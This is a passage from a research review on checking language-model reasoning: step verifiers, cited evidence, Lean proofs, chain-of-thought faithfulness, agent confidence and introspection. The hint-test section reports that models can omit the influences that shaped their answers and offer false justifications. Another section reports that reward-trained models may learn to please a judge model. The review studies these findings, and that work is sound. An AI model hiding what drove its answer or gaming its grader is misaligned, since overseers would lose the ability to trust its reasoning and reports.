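| Logic | Reversed reasoning | Infers from "all members may vote" that all voters are members |
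| Logic | Wrong argument reading | Treats a premise as the conclusion |
| Logic | Rule violation | Seats two people together against a stated rule |
| Logic | Overreaching claim | Turns "may cause" into "causes" |

For the test set, four annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 chains of thought, and a fifth person settled disagreements. On the fact questions, 44% to 49% of the steps lacked support, compared with 29% to 31% on the logic questions. The researchers chose chains on which three language-model judges had disagreed, so these rates are not typical.

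Among the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so an accuracy test would count them as correct. Some of the unsupported steps may have been irrelevant to the answer. Others may have been true, since GRACE counts a fact the model remembered from training as unsupported if the passages don't contain it.

Pham and colleagues then asked models to find the unsupported steps and name the type of error. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors found). The bottom row is calculated from the published error rates, on the assumption that F1 refers to the unsupported steps, as is usual.

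| Detector | Finding errors | Naming the type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Flagging every step | 55 | – |

If the best detector has equal precision and recall, it misses about 18 of every 100 unsupported steps, and about 18 of every 100 steps it flags are false alarms. The two small models without special training do worse than a program that flags every step. The annotators agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.82), so unclear labels probably explain only part of the detectors' errors.

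The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3.5-27B. It was one of the three judges whose disagreements determined which chains entered the test, so the test contains an unusual number of cases that it or another judge got wrong. A list of error types also helps. Without it, Gemma 4's score for finding errors fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7.

### Verifiers trained on labelled steps

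A detector that scores each step, called a process reward model, can also guide a model. It estimates the probability that the latest step is right, given the question and the reasoning so far. A program can sample many solutions and keep the one whose weakest step scores highest, or use the scores as rewards in training.

The verifier learns from labelled steps. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a well-known collection of mathematical solutions. Pham and colleagues describe two later projects, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that replace most of this human labelling with checks of the final answer. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many attempts reach the right answer.

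Such a verifier can miss errors partly because labels based on final answers are sometimes wrong. If a step contains a sign error but the model corrects it in half of its attempts, the step gets the same label as a valid step in a hard problem that the model solves half the time. A verifier can also miss omissions, because it judges only the steps that are written down. For example, a proof about all integers may cover only the even ones and still contain no false step.

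The longer a solution is, the more likely a verifier is to wrongly reject at least one of its steps. If it rejects 5% of valid steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in 64% of flawless 20-step solutions. Lowering the score a step needs to pass would reduce these mistakes but let more errors through.

Sampling many solutions makes the verifier's remaining mistakes more harmful. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 at a hard problem is right, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. About ten of every eleven accepted solutions will then be wrong. A verifier that performs very well on ordinary problems can therefore be unreliable on the hardest ones.

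Pham and colleagues cite work reporting that verifiers trained on mathematics also transfer poorly to reasoning about text. They trained their own verifier on GRACE and used it to reward three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the answer score on fact questions, followed by the percentage of steps that Qwen3.5-27B judged to be supported.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7, 67.7% | 49.1, 77.3% | 53.2, 78.3% |
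| Reward for the answer | 39.1, 63.6% | 53.8, 77.7% | 60.2, 76.1% |
| Reward for the answer and the steps | 40.1, 74.6% | 55.2, 78.7% | 63.5, 79.1% |

Rewarding only the answer made the smallest and largest models better at answering but worse at supporting their steps. Adding the step reward reversed this loss and improved the answers a little further. The gains in support for the 4B and 8B models are small, and the evidence for them is partly circular because Qwen3.5-27B, which judged the support, also helped label the verifier's training examples. The trained models may therefore only have learned to write steps that Qwen3.5-27B rates highly. Gains were similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, but another Gemma 4 model had also helped with the labels. The evidence for better answers is stronger because their score doesn't depend on either judge.

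### Rewarding steps for the evidence they cite

*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) trains small models to cite the evidence for every step when they answer questions about a table. The model writes a claim such as "Team A had 15 wins", followed by the row and column numbers of the cells it relies on. Readers can then check each claim against those cells, which they couldn't do with only a verifier's score or a citation for the final answer.

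Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from 900 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, with another 100 set aside for validation. It then generates eight candidate answers to each of 500 questions, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{support}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{brief}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

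- $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer.
- $R_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of cited cells that exist in the table.
- $R_{\text{support}}$ is the average probability, according to an entailment model, that the values in a step's cited cells imply the step. A step without citations gets 0.
- $R_{\text{brief}}$ gives a step full credit for up to three cells and nothing for eight or more, with a steady decline in between.
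- $R_{\text{format}}$ is $-1$ if a program can't read the output and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the answer is right and has two steps. The first step cites two cells that imply it with probability 0.9, and the second cites five cells that imply it with probability 0.5. If all the cells exist, the reward is $1 + 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 1.81$, out of a possible 2.

Across six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, average support rose from 0.224 after the first stage to 0.826 after the second. The table shows how removing parts of the reward affected the two largest models. Each cell gives support, then the answer score.

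| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.234, 0.576 | 0.288, 0.555 |
| Full reward | 0.977, 0.619 | 0.972, 0.647 |
| Without $R_{\text{support}}$ | 0.117, 0.635 | 0.031, 0.638 |
| Without $R_{\text{brief}}$ | 0.952, 0.612 | 0.899, 0.626 |

Without the support term, the models still cited real cells in the right format and their answers were about as good as before, but the cited cells had almost nothing to do with the claims. A correct answer with a correctly formatted citation therefore doesn't show that the cited cells support the reasoning.

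The support scores warrant caution because the same entailment model supplies both the reward and the final measurement. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge the problem and call for human evaluation. They argue that the collapse without the support reward partly addresses the concern, but a model that had only learned to get high scores from the entailment model would show the same collapse.

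The reward may also discourage some legitimate reasoning. If a question asks how many of ten teams won more than five games, a step that counts them needs ten cells, so its $R_{\text{brief}}$ is zero. Training shortened the outputs by 40% to 55%, and some models ended up writing a single step. The researchers leave open whether such short reasoning is efficient or too compressed.

The RSAT paper also concludes that a model must cite while it reasons, because adding citations in a second pass produced readable output only 12.7% of the time on average. But the models used for the second pass had no training in the required format, whereas RSAT's models had learned it from examples. The comparison shows that small models struggle with the format when they haven't been trained in it, and gives little evidence about how good citations added later could be.

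### Running code and checking proofs

Verifiers and entailment models estimate whether a step is right, but for some steps a program can determine this exactly. If a model writes its arithmetic as code, an interpreter computes the exact result, regardless of how plausible the model's wording is.

The interpreter doesn't check whether the code fits the problem. Suppose a shop raises a price of £50 by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The final price is £48. If a model writes `50 * 1.2 - 50 * 0.2`, the interpreter evaluates the expression correctly but returns £50, because the code calculates the second 20% from the original price instead of the raised one.

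Formal proof extends this kind of check to mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. Once the kernel accepts a complete proof, there is practically no doubt that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

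The remaining doubt is about what that statement means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that looks right when read as ordinary notation may therefore claim something different for small numbers. An author can also include assumptions that contradict each other, such as that a number is both above 5 and below 3. Any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept the theorem even though it applies to nothing.

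These limits matter because language models now write proofs that few people can judge. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems with an internal model. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. For ten further results in August, OpenAI also provided Lean proofs. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz reported that the code contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This rules out gaps marked with that placeholder, but not an unsuitable definition or an extra axiom.

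### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

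OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

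The withdrawn and revised manuscripts, in which someone had found a problem within days, make up only 2.4% of the collection, but few people had read the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help readers estimate the risk of error, because the harder the problems were for the model, the more the reliability of its apparent successes depends on the check used to select them.

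A Lean proof may also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two different proofs.

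If Hansen is right, Lean verified the theorem but not the written argument. A mathematician who only wants to use the result can rely on the code, provided that the formal statement is the intended one. But anyone who studies the paper to learn why the result holds is reading a proof that Lean has not checked. The 42% figure therefore counts results that have a formalisation, whether or not the formalisation matches the manuscript.

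A person can compare a formal statement with the original much faster than they can check a long proof, because they only need to read the statement and its definitions. Two people could also translate the theorem independently and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. A misreading would then go unnoticed only if both people made it. This works for mathematics and parts of programming, but most claims about a company report or a patient's history can't be written as theorems.

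### Testing a model with planted hints

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it. But faithfulness matters, as it does for citations, when readers can't check the steps themselves or when they want to predict what the model will do in other cases. Suppose a model recommends a job applicant, citing her experience and languages. An employer could confirm both from her CV, but would not learn whether the model had preferred her because of her name, or how it treats applicants with other names.

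In the usual test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor chose B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 50 answers switch to the hinted option and 20 of those chains mention the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. Some answers would have changed without a hint, so careful researchers also measure how often this happens.

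Chen, Benton and colleagues used planted hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites this and two other papers as evidence that models can leave such hints out of their written reasoning, and sometimes give elaborate but false justifications for a wrong hinted answer. All three cited papers predate the current generation of models.

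A hint test has a clear result when the model switches its answer without mentioning the hint, because the written reasoning then omits something that affected the answer. A result where the model does mention the hint is harder to interpret, because developers may have trained it to do so, and it may still omit other influences that nobody planted. The test also can't show which of the written steps affected the answer.

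### Removing steps to measure their influence

Wei and colleagues address this last problem with a method called AttriCoT, which measures how much each written step influences every later one.

1. **Split.** A program divides the question, the chain of thought and the answer into units, such as sentences.
2. **Remove.** It deletes one unit at a time and runs the model on the remaining text, without generating anything new.
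3. **Measure.** For each later unit, it computes the average log-probability that the model gives to the original tokens.
4. **Fit.** A linear regression estimates the influence of each earlier unit.

If $S_t$ is the average log-probability of unit $t$, the regression has the form

$$S_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{j<t} \beta_{j,t}\, z_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is present and 0 if the program has removed it. When the program removes only one unit at a time and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients, $\beta_{j,t}$ is simply the drop in $S_t$ when unit $j$ disappears. If deleting a step lowers the average log-probability of the answer from $-0.2$ to $-0.9$, the step's influence is 0.7. The typical probability of a token in the answer has then fallen by half, from 0.82 to 0.41.

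For a question of 5 sentences and a response of 40 units, the method takes 45 runs plus one on the original text, and estimates the influence between all pairs. It needs the model's log-probabilities but not its internal activations.

The researchers tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. They removed the units AttriCoT ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. A larger total fall gives a higher score. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, AttriCoT beat the stronger version of its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, by 3% to 19%. This test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT ranks steps by almost the same quantity the test measures.

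They also asked each model to rank the steps that had mattered for each part of its own output. On GSM8K, rankings from the better of two prompts scored only 40% to 54% as high as AttriCoT's. The models' rankings were clearly worse than a direct measurement, but without a score for random rankings, it is unclear whether they reflected the models' dependence on the steps at all.

The method has limits even as a measure of influence between pieces of text. If two steps give the same intermediate result, deleting either may change nothing, so both can look unimportant. Deleting the sentence that introduces a name makes later mentions less likely, whether or not the sentence matters to the argument. Wei and colleagues also say that they don't study the model's internal reasoning. A high score shows that the model uses the written step when it predicts the later text, but not that it uses the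 step for the reason given.

Direct influence can also miss the source of an idea. Suppose a model derives a first step entirely from sentence A of the question, and then bases its answer 80% on that step and 20% on sentence B. A method that considers only direct links between the question and the answer would credit everything to B. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the indirect route as well. They scale the influences on each piece of generated text so that they add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The total influence is then

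$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where each power of $A$ adds paths with one more link. In the example, sentence A gets its proper 80%. Their method improved on direct attribution by up to 40% on average, but it sets negative influences to zero. A step that rules out a wrong option by making it less likely can therefore disappear from the explanation.

### Whether harder tasks make reasoning more faithful

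Wei and colleagues also cite opposing work by Von Arx and Deng from 2025, which suggests that chains of thought may become more faithful as tasks get harder. One plausible explanation is that a transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token. Those layers can be enough to use a simple hint without mentioning it, but a problem that needs more successive operations than they can perform forces the model to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. On this view, hint tests show that a model can hide an influence that takes little computation, but they may exaggerate how much it could hide when it needs written steps to solve a problem.

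Earlier research that Wei and colleagues cite fits this explanation, because it found evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones do. A larger model can solve more problems without writing out the steps, so a task that once required written reasoning may stop requiring it as models improve.

AttriCoT's results give mixed support to the idea that difficulty matters. In all four models, removing the most influential units had a greater effect on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles than on GSM8K's easier problems. But the effect was smaller on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, than on GSM8K. The need for intermediate results could matter more than difficulty, since the logic puzzles require many linked deductions, while a science question may be hard mainly because few people know the relevant facts. The scores can't establish this, because they measure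 the effect on all later text, not only the final answer, and may also depend on how many steps a model writes. A better test would lengthen the chain of deductions in otherwise similar puzzles and measure how much the final answer depends on the written steps.

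## Uncertainty in long tasks with tools

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. After each step it reads the result and chooses what to do next. An early error can therefore spoil every later step that relies on it. Tool results add new evidence, which may also be wrong. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so a warning is useful only if it comes before the action.

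### How errors add up

If a task needs $N$ steps, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, the probability of completing the task is 90% for 10 steps, just under 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

The steps in a real task aren't independent, because an agent reads its own earlier output. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models only had to look up numbers and keep a running sum. Errors in the history caused further errors regardless of model size, but letting the model think before each answer removed the effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. Telling models to check their work did not fully fix it. Showing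 them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older ones.

Multiplying a 99% success rate over 100 steps gives about a 37% chance of completing a run without an error. The product is exact if each step has a 99% chance of success when all earlier steps have succeeded, even if errors depend on one another. If 99% is the average success rate over all steps, the product is too low when errors cluster in the same runs. For example, if an agent makes 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each, about 37 runs would have no errors if the errors were scattered at random, but 99 would have none if all the errors fell in one run.

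*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this clustering in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores. A step counted as wrong if it moved the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average step accuracies gave a 49% chance of 20 steps without an error, but the measured rate was 62%.

The simple formula also assumes that every error is fatal. If an agent repairs half of its errors, its fatal errors fall from 1% to 0.5% of steps, and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it repairs 80%, it completes them 82% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes, from a model with clean, contaminated and failed states, that long-run survival depends mainly on how fast the agent detects and repairs errors. It also cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own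 mistakes.

An agent that can repair an error may still run out of steps. In ALFWorld, agents had at most 50 steps. After a first error, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B got as close to the goal as they had been before it in about 60% of runs, but completed the task in only 10% and 8%. They completed 78% and 71% of the runs without an error, as calculated from the published figures. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps spent on repairs. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors, so difficulty may explain part of it.

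### Measuring confidence during a run

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the kind of method and the stage of the task, such as planning, retrieval or memory. Distinguishing their five sources of uncertainty is useful because they call for different responses. The examples here are invented.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Delete the old logs", with no date | Ask the user |
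| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know a program's current version | Search or hand over |
| Tools and environment | Two websites list different prices | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Earlier errors | The agent misread a file name ten steps ago | Go back or make a new plan |
| Other agents | Copies of one model agree on the same mistake | Weigh the claims and keep dissenting views |

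Of the 120 papers, 18 apply repeated sampling to retrieval, which is the most common combination, and none studies verbalised confidence in planning.

The paper also proposes testing an agent's confidence by having it state, after every step, the probability that it will complete the whole task. The evaluator compares these forecasts with the final outcome, so nobody has to label individual steps. The ECE over all the forecasts is called trajectory-checkpoint ECE, or TC-ECE.

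Pooling forecasts from different checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success, but the success rate is 80% at early checkpoints and 40% at late ones. With equal numbers of each, TC-ECE is zero. The protocol therefore also reports the average forecast minus the success rate at each stage of the run. It compares every method with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken so far. The baseline can't use the total length of the run, which is unknown until the run ends.

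The tests used 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and 134 ALFWorld games, which the agents played several times. The table gives TC-ECE and then AUROC.

| Method | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.650, 0.293 |
| Stated forecast, recalibrated | 0.028, 0.588 | 0.008, 0.549 | below 0.001, 0.498 |
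| Product of step confidences | 0.084, 0.630 | 0.193, 0.732 | 0.093, 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.046, 0.562 | 0.021, 0.755 | 0.009, 0.768 |

No method predicted failure best in every setting. On ALFWorld, counting steps predicted failure better than asking the agent, because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit. On HotpotQA, most runs took exactly three steps, so the count carried little information, and the product of step confidences ranked runs best. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, its forecasts also ranked runs better than the step count, but their calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.248, about twice that of the much weaker Qwen model.

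Recalibration gave Llama a nearly perfect TC-ECE by assigning almost every checkpoint the same probability, about 11%, which doesn't help distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed. Llama's original forecasts were misleading. They exceeded the success rate by 30 percentage points over the first ten steps and by 83 points over the last ten, so the average forecast must have risen from roughly 60% to at least 83% while the actual chance of success fell.

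Forecasts late in the run were 29 to 83 points too high across all four combinations of model and task, although Gemini's figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. A run that lasts beyond 40 steps is usually going badly, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

Multiplying step confidences compounds small errors. If an agent claims 90% confidence in each of four independent steps but is right 70% of the time, the product is 66%, while the true chance of getting all four right is 24%. Some specialised estimators try to do better. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at critical steps, UProp samples alternative actions to measure how much uncertainty each decision adds, and Holistic Trajectory Calibration fits a simple model to features of the whole run. Lin and colleagues didn't test any of these, so their results don't show whether such methods beat a step count.

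### Whether models can forecast their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success before attempting each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could distinguish feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family.

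A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure by offering each one nine contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and saw the results of its earlier attempts. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn $0.50 per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 changed little and roughly broke even. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after failing half of the time.

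The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more selective, with little gain in AUROC. Being selective is profitable if the forecasts carry some information. For example, a model that accepts half of the contracts and succeeds on 65% of those earns $0.15 per contract offered. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem. They switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment so that a model could not solve the task before making its forecast.

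In the third experiment, ten models fixed software faults from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after each tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The final forecast ranked tasks significantly better than the first for only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked the same question with newer models and harder tasks, 100 faults from SWE-bench Pro. They had a second copy of the model judge the task before the attempt, during it, or after reading the finished code. In a variant of the last condition, they told this reviewer to look for bugs before judging.

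| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the code than after. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer saw a patch that turned out to be wrong.

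Opus 4.5's average predicted chance of success fell during the attempt, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was similar in successful and failed attempts, so it was little help in telling them apart. In the other two studies, overconfidence rose instead, possibly because in those studies the agent doing the work gave the forecasts, whereas here they came from a separate reviewer whose prompt mentioned signs of confusion.

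Looking for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts almost equally for good and bad code, and rescaling that model's ordinary forecasts gave an ECE of 0.01 without a bug search. The other two models' forecasts fell more for bad code, which would be a real improvement in judgement, but this difference was not statistically significant.

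### Thinking longer, asking and handing over

An agent can also use a forecast to choose its next action. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use uncertainty this way while the model is still working. UnCert-CoT, for example, measures uncertainty at the start of a new line of code and has the model write out its reasoning only if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A badly chosen threshold makes the model think too much or too little. MUR instead tracks uncertainty over several steps and uses more computation where uncertainty accumulates. This cut computation by over half while improving accuracy.

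If the request itself is unclear, more thinking won't help, and the agent should ask. One method chooses the question $q$ whose answer $A_q$ is expected to reveal most about the user's intention $\theta$, given the history $h$:

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_q I(\theta; A_q \mid h)$$

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old logs", which could refer to either of two folders and either of two cut-off dates, with all four combinations equally likely. Asking which folder the user means gains 1 bit of information. Asking whether they mean one particular folder and date gains only 0.81 bits, because the answer will probably be no. The agent should ask only if the gain justifies the interruption. It should check for itself whether another program still needs the logs, since the user may not know.

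Handing a task to a person makes sense when the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of their time, so high uncertainty alone is a poor reason to hand over. Suppose a failure costs £100 and the person's time costs £10. If the agent fails 30% of the time and the person 25%, the agent should keep the task, because its expected loss is £30 and handing over has an expected cost of £35. If the person fails only 5% of the time, the agent should hand over, because the expected cost of doing so falls to £15.

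Conformal prediction can also trigger a request for help. KnowNo, a robot planner, acts if its prediction set contains one action and asks a person if it contains several. But the guarantee on errors weakens over a long task. If each decision has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 20 decisions could be as high as 100% without assumptions about how errors depend on one another.

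### Searching only when uncertain

An agent that always searches spends time and money looking up answers it could give correctly without searching, and distracting passages can lead it to wrong answers. The agent can instead estimate its uncertainty first and search only if that uncertainty is high.

In experiments, searching only when the model is uncertain clearly reduces the number of searches, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025) triggered searches with Eccentricity, a graph-based measure of disagreement between sampled answers. This gave an F1 score of 0.605, compared with 0.552 for always searching, with half as many searches. In another of the paper's comparisons, always searching scored higher than both selective methods but needed almost twice as many searches. These search counts don't include the extra answers that the model must generate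 to compute the measure.

*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) counted both searches and model calls. Its uncertainty methods needed less than one search and at most two model calls per question on average. On questions that need one fact, they beat more elaborate ways of deciding when to search, and they roughly matched them on questions that combine several facts. They also did better than searching every time. However, the comparison uses the best uncertainty method for each dataset, which a developer couldn't pick without seeing the results. An ideal estimator that always knew when the model needed help would have been both more accurate and more efficient.

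The threshold controls the trade-off between accuracy and the number of searches. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), performance improved slightly with more frequent searching and fell slightly with less. A small loss in accuracy might therefore be acceptable when each search costs money, but might not be when the agent answers medical questions.

An agent needs to judge whether to trust search results, as well as when to search. Zhang and colleagues point out that most methods address whether to call a tool but don't account for possible errors in what it returns. A confident agent that receives a false search result may rely on it in every later step.

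### When an intervention does harm

Two runs with the same risk of failure may need different treatment. An agent that opens the wrong file loses one step, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Lin and colleagues therefore argue for estimating how much intervening would improve the outcome compared with letting the agent continue.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple rule for this. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening helps if $pr > (1-p)d$, which means

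$$p > p^{*} = \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If an intervention rescues 20% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones, it reduces the overall failure rate only when more than about 33% of runs would fail without it. For an agent that fails 25% of its tasks, the intervention would raise the failure rate to 27.5%.

The paper recommends measuring $r$ and $d$ on 50 to 100 tasks before switching the intervention on. With 50 tasks and a failure rate of 25%, the estimate of $r$ would rest on only about 12 failures, so a developer should leave a wide margin. When the share of successful runs that an intervention ruins is larger than the share of failing runs it rescues, the paper describes running the task several times and choosing the best result as safer. This works only for tasks that the agent can repeat without side effects, such as drafting code in a separate copy of a project, and not for tasks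 such as sending a payment.

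## Whether a model's reports about itself draw on self-knowledge

An agent that forecasts a 30% chance of success may be drawing on its own internal state, or it may only be judging that the task looks hard, which anyone who read the task could do. The same doubt applies to confidence in answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people and 20% of questions about obscure people, and a test contains equal numbers of both. An observer who states 90% confidence for every famous name and 20% for every obscure one would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.85 without seeing the model's activations. If the model states the same numbers, its confidence is accurate, but this is not evidence that it has access to its own state.

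The source of a model's confidence score matters little to a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, until the model changes. If a developer removes a topic from the training data, questions about it look as easy as before, so a score based on how easy they look stays high even if the model can no longer answer them. The source also matters when there is no answer key to check a model's report against, such as when it explains why it refused a request.

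Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information about a model's state that the model can use but an outsider can't infer from the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that an experiment can easily seem to demonstrate privileged access. It re-examines a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which a model reads a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the model's activations to measure how strongly it held to what it had learned in training, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group from a few examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the same groups from the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the rest of the prompt or the model's later layers. The classifiers were right 50% of the time for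 Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. How often the names appear in text may be enough to explain both results.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests for privileged access by comparing two models. Both are trained on the same record of how the first model behaves, then asked to predict the first model's behaviour on new tasks. If the first model does better, it may be using information that isn't in the record.

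In a typical question, the model sees an unfinished sentence and must predict the second character of the text it would have written next, without writing out that text or any reasoning. The researchers checked the prediction by running the model on the sentence separately. They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. Before this training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The table gives their accuracy afterwards. The last row comes from a separate test of whether the model changes its answer when a user questions it.

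| Behaviour to predict | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 36.6% | 49.4% |
| Whether Llama gives in to the user | 74.5% | 76.5% |

Each model predicted its own short answers better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't help much, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

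Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the training questions asked the model about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

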